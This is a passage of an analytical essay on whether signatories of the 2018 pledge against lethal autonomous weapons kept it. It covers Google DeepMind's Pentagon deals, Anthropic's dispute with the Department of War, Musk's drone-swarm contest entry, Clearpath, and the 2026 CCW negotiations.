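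PAX recommended that, in addition to making a public promise, companies have an ethics committee assess each project, add a clause to their contracts forbidding use in lethal autonomous weapons, and keep employees informed about what they were working on. The pledge contains none of these other measures, although signatories were free to adopt them.

Some companies had considered the question and taken the other side, so a better publicised pledge would not have won them over. The head of SparkCognition, an American AI firm, thought that restrictions on autonomous weapons would stifle innovation. Amazon's chief executive warned that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense, "this country is going to be in trouble".

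### Google's principles

Google's refusal, the most important by a large company in those years, began with its staff. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed an open letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images. In June, Google's managers decided not to renew the contract (Klare, 2019, *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*). They also published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".

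The pledge can hardly have caused this, since FLI announced it only in July. Public alarm about military AI probably contributed to both, and some of the same people were involved, as the signatures of Dean and his colleagues show. But the employees had power over Google that FLI lacked, because they knew about a particular contract and the company depended on their work.

Google's principles were broader than the pledge in that they also covered weapons fired by a human. They were looser about general technology, such as an image-recognition service, which does not have injury as its "principal purpose" even if an army later uses it to find targets. The pledge's ban on support might rule out supplying such a service. Google also set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals, and told PAX that it had carried out more than 100 reviews. The pledge had no such procedure, but Google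 remained free to change its principles, and did so in 2025.

### The robot makers' letter of 2022

Clearpath made a different kind of pledge in October 2022, when it published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. The six companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Of the six, only Clearpath had signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation.

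The letter covers cases that the pledge leaves out. The pledge allows a robot dog with a rifle on its back if a soldier fires it by remote control, because a human controls it, but any of the six companies would break the letter's promise by building one. That promise applies only to general-purpose robots. The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

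They also promised to review how customers intended to use their robots "when possible". This at least addresses the problem of someone arming a robot after it is sold, which Gariepy said had happened with Clearpath's robots. But a review before the sale depends on the customer telling the truth, and the robot may change hands several times afterwards.

Unitree, a Chinese company, has had the most visible trouble of this kind. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers exercising with Cambodian forces displayed robot dogs carrying rifles, and the machines looked like Unitree's. The company has denied selling to the military. If that is true, the incident points to Unitree's limited control over resale more than to a deliberate breach. There is no well-documented case of any of the six companies building an armed robot in defiance of the letter.

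### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was founded after FLI launched the pledge, and its refusal has been the costliest so far. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, later insisted on the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

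On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up the company's safeguards on Claude. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

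Amodei defined the weapons much as FLI had, but unlike Clearpath, he objected only to their reliability. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but it declined. A signatory of the 2018 pledge could not have made that offer, because it would mean taking part in the weapons' development.

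The next day, Tegmark commended Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at other AI companies for defending the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control (Tegmark, 2026, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*). This credits Anthropic with a firmer position than Amodei's, which was "not yet" rather than "never".

The department carried out its threat to blacklist Anthropic under two separate legal designations, which the company challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The upheld designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.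 Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic's losses are public, unlike any that Clearpath may have had, so the refusal is hard to dismiss as free publicity. The losses also give other suppliers a reason to agree to the department's terms. Amodei had offered to help the department move smoothly to another provider if it dropped Claude, so a single company's refusal might delay the military without denying it the technology.

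Tegmark concluded that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to turn the limits into law. This is consistent with the pledge, in which the companies' promises were only a stopgap. But by then the stopgap had lasted nearly eight years, and the company under pressure had never signed the pledge.

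## Have the signatories kept the pledge?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could not enforce the pledge, so compliance depended heavily on shame. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal AI researcher who signed it, argued in 2018 that shame had worked before. Public pressure led American companies to stop making anti-personnel land mines, he said, even though the United States never joined the 1997 treaty against them.

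If autonomous weapons are like land mines, one would expect companies to stop working on them even without a law, and signatories to stop first, since critics can quote their own promise at them. Google's exit from the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018, after roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, fits that prediction. But Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

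The comparison with land mines is weak in other ways. Most governments had joined the mine treaty, so campaigners could appeal to it even in a country that had not. The Pentagon had stopped ordering new anti-personnel mines by the late 1990s, so American firms gave up little business. A mine is easy to recognise, whereas an AI model that summarises reports can also help choose targets. If it does so on a classified network, the public will probably never hear about it.

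Shaming also requires people who are willing to speak publicly. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner asked Bengio for a public statement supporting the company and opposing unregulated killer robots. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Bengio's office declined and gave no reason.

### Google DeepMind

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI Principles, along with a similar promise about surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Both he and DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge. In a later interview he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is hard to accept, because the old principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, whereas Hassabis now described weighing each project's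 benefits against its harms. Turner objected that nobody can violate a principle of deciding case by case.

Turner also argued, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, that the 2025 change itself appears to violate the pledge. This overstates the case, because Google's principles and DeepMind's pledge were separate promises, and Google could drop its principles without helping anyone build a lethal autonomous weapon. DeepMind did not publicly withdraw from the pledge, and its name was still on FLI's list in late 2025.

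The contracts that followed are harder to defend. In late April 2026 Google amended an agreement with the Pentagon to allow the use of Gemini, DeepMind's AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with such agreements. Work on classified networks can include mission planning and weapons targeting.

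Under one clause of the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Google told reporters that it remained committed to that limit. But "should not" expresses an expectation, and critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) said that the language was not legally binding. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

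The word "appropriate" is another difficulty, because oversight by a human "on the loop", who can only cancel an attack, might count as appropriate. If that person does nothing, the weapon selects and engages its target "without human intervention", which the signatories renounced. The Pentagon could therefore follow the clause faithfully and still use Gemini in a weapon that DeepMind promised not to support.

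A breach of the pledge under this deal is plausible but unproven, and the deal's terms make it unlikely that DeepMind's managers would know if one occurred. Turner considered the defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and replied that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". His reply has some force, particularly because Google agreed to help change the filters, which goes beyond selling a finished product. But there is no public evidence that anyone has put Gemini into a lethal autonomous weapon, and if no one has, DeepMind has not supported one. Google, which made the contract, never signed the pledge, but this is a weak defence for DeepMind because DeepMind builds the model.

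In Google's favour, it withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. The company officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). So Google's reviewers could apparently still stop a project when it was plainly connected with weapons. The classified agreement gives them much less to review, because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google about each use.

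### The staff's response

DeepMind employees began objecting well before Google agreed to the deal. About 250 of them signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a personal signatory of the pledge, to resist it. Dean joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a seven-member review body, including two members from Google's cloud business. Under the proposal, Google's leaders could overrule the body, but the company would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy people to have the proposal evaluated, but Turner says they never evaluated it.

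In April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google went ahead with a deal without announcing it internally, and Turner heard of it late at night through a group chat. He left on 9 June.

Fortune (2026) asked whether employees still have any real power over how customers use the technology they create. Employees had less success than in 2018, and far fewer of them signed. Their protests still had some effect. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief supporting Anthropic had added to their doubts. This is close to what Bengio had in mind, except that here the customer was worried about the supplier's ethical objections. The officials' reluctance delayed the deal at most.

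More staff left in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her objection was much broader than the pledge, because she did not want to help a company whose technology made it easier to escalate a war, whether a person or a machine chose the targets. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to.

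Turner thought the people who signed personally had three honest options: explain publicly how staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held to it, or quit. Dean left Google by early August. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon. Leaving ended any support Dean was giving through Google, but if he left for another reason, his departure is little evidence that he felt bound by the pledge. Hassabis had argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. That argument supports military work in general, but does not explain how a signatory can accept a contract without a firm exclusion for autonomous weapons.

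### Elon Musk

Musk's companies were still competing in the Pentagon's drone contest after Google withdrew. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported on 16 February that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered. It called this a new direction for Musk, who had argued against making "new tools for killing people".

The Pentagon had opened the contest on 13 January. It wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), companies would work through increasingly difficult "sprints" and had to complete each one to go on to the next. The organisers promised successful companies immediate follow-on contracts so that the military could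 use the software at scale.

The competition was to have five phases over six months, beginning with software and ending in real-world tests. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later phases include "target acquisition" (finding and fixing on a target) and eventually attack. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. OpenAI, which took part through a partner company, limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded weapons integration and target selection.

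The commander's spoken order determines whether such a swarm meets the pledge's definition. If she orders the drones to destroy a particular vehicle, a human has selected the target. If she tells them to clear a valley of enemy fighters and they decide who is a fighter, the swarm is selecting and engaging people by itself. The same software might carry out both orders. Paul Scharre's comparison of a missile that searches one square kilometre with one that searches a thousand applies here too, because the order can be as narrow or as broad as the commander chooses.

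The organisers' assurances do not establish that a person would authorise each attack. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that the human must keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", but a person can understand what a swarm is doing without approving every attack. Some defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to translating commands. But if older software then found and attacked the targets, there would still be no human in the loop.

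Musk signed the pledge only for himself, so SpaceX and xAI cannot have broken it, but he may have, since he ran both companies. Reports do not say whether he approved the entry, though it is hard to imagine he was unaware of it. Whether he broke the pledge depends mostly on how the finished weapon selects targets. If it can choose people by itself, he has broken his promise. If it needs a person to choose every target, he has kept to the wording while doing work he used to speak against.

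The contest should have finished in the summer of 2026, but there seems to be no public report of how it ended or how far SpaceX and xAI got, so it is unclear whether the pledge was breached.

Musk's change of direction is easier to establish. xAI has a $200 million Pentagon contract and, like Google, has given the military broad access to its models on classified networks. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Musk, the former Republican politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Hegseth also announced a new command to expand the armed forces' use of autonomous and robotic systems. The Pentagon intends to establish it by October 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarised the plans.

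*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that the memorandum authorising the study calls for American dominance in "new ways of fighting" based on AI, autonomy and robotics, among other technologies. Leading such a study is compatible with the pledge if Musk recommends keeping a human decision before each killing. If he recommends weapons without one, he would be supporting their development, at least on Lucy Suchman's strict view of a signatory's duties. The 120 days run until about the end of January 2027.

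### Clearpath

Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of factory equipment, completed its purchase of Clearpath in October 2023, and Gariepy became a vice president at Rockwell. Since then, neither company seems to have publicly reaffirmed, extended or dropped the commitment against lethal autonomous weapons. There also seems to be no public account of what military work Clearpath does now. Its last known promise about weapons is the robot makers' letter of October 2022.

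Nothing public suggests that Clearpath has broken the pledge or changed its policy. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody monitors signatories and the company would not have had to announce a change. The pledge also does not bind a company that acquires a signatory, and a parent company can give military work to another division, as Google could with DeepMind.

Most of the conditions that made the original promise credible are gone. In 2014 Clearpath was a small private company whose staff could see what it was building, and Gariepy could turn down a job on the spot. He is now one executive at Rockwell, a listed corporation with tens of thousands of employees. Because he signed the pledge personally, he would break his word by working on a lethal autonomous weapon there, but he may not be able to stop others from doing so.

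A short statement from Rockwell would clear up most of this. The company would give up little by making one if, as seems likely, it was mainly interested in the factory robots made by Clearpath's OTTO division. That may also explain its silence, since a firm with no plans to build weapons may see no reason to discuss them.

### The missing law

The signatories had promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons while they waited for governments to act. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to open negotiations on an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The best chance to do so came that November, at a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva.

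Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the members start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority early in the week supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, so the account is not neutral, but it gives the most detail about how the proposal shrank.

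Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States also worked to weaken the text. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". The countries that wanted a treaty kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

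The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged to reporters that the glass could be half full or half empty, ABC News reported. Max Tegmark, who had announced the pledge eight years earlier, called the agreement "empty". Nakamitsu's hopeful reading has some basis, because the expert group previously had only to formulate elements of a possible instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself by a set date. But Russia and the United States can still each veto the result. The countries that wanted a treaty had also conceded a great deal before the last objections, since even the two o'clock draft left open whether the instrument would be binding.

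Løvold concluded that countries serious about binding rules would have to seek them outside the CCW. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, who had worried in 2014 that Clearpath's stand might harm the company, agreed in a comment below the article. The precedent Bengio chose for leaving the CCW is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. When the convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the convention, and they finished it the following year without Russia or the United States.
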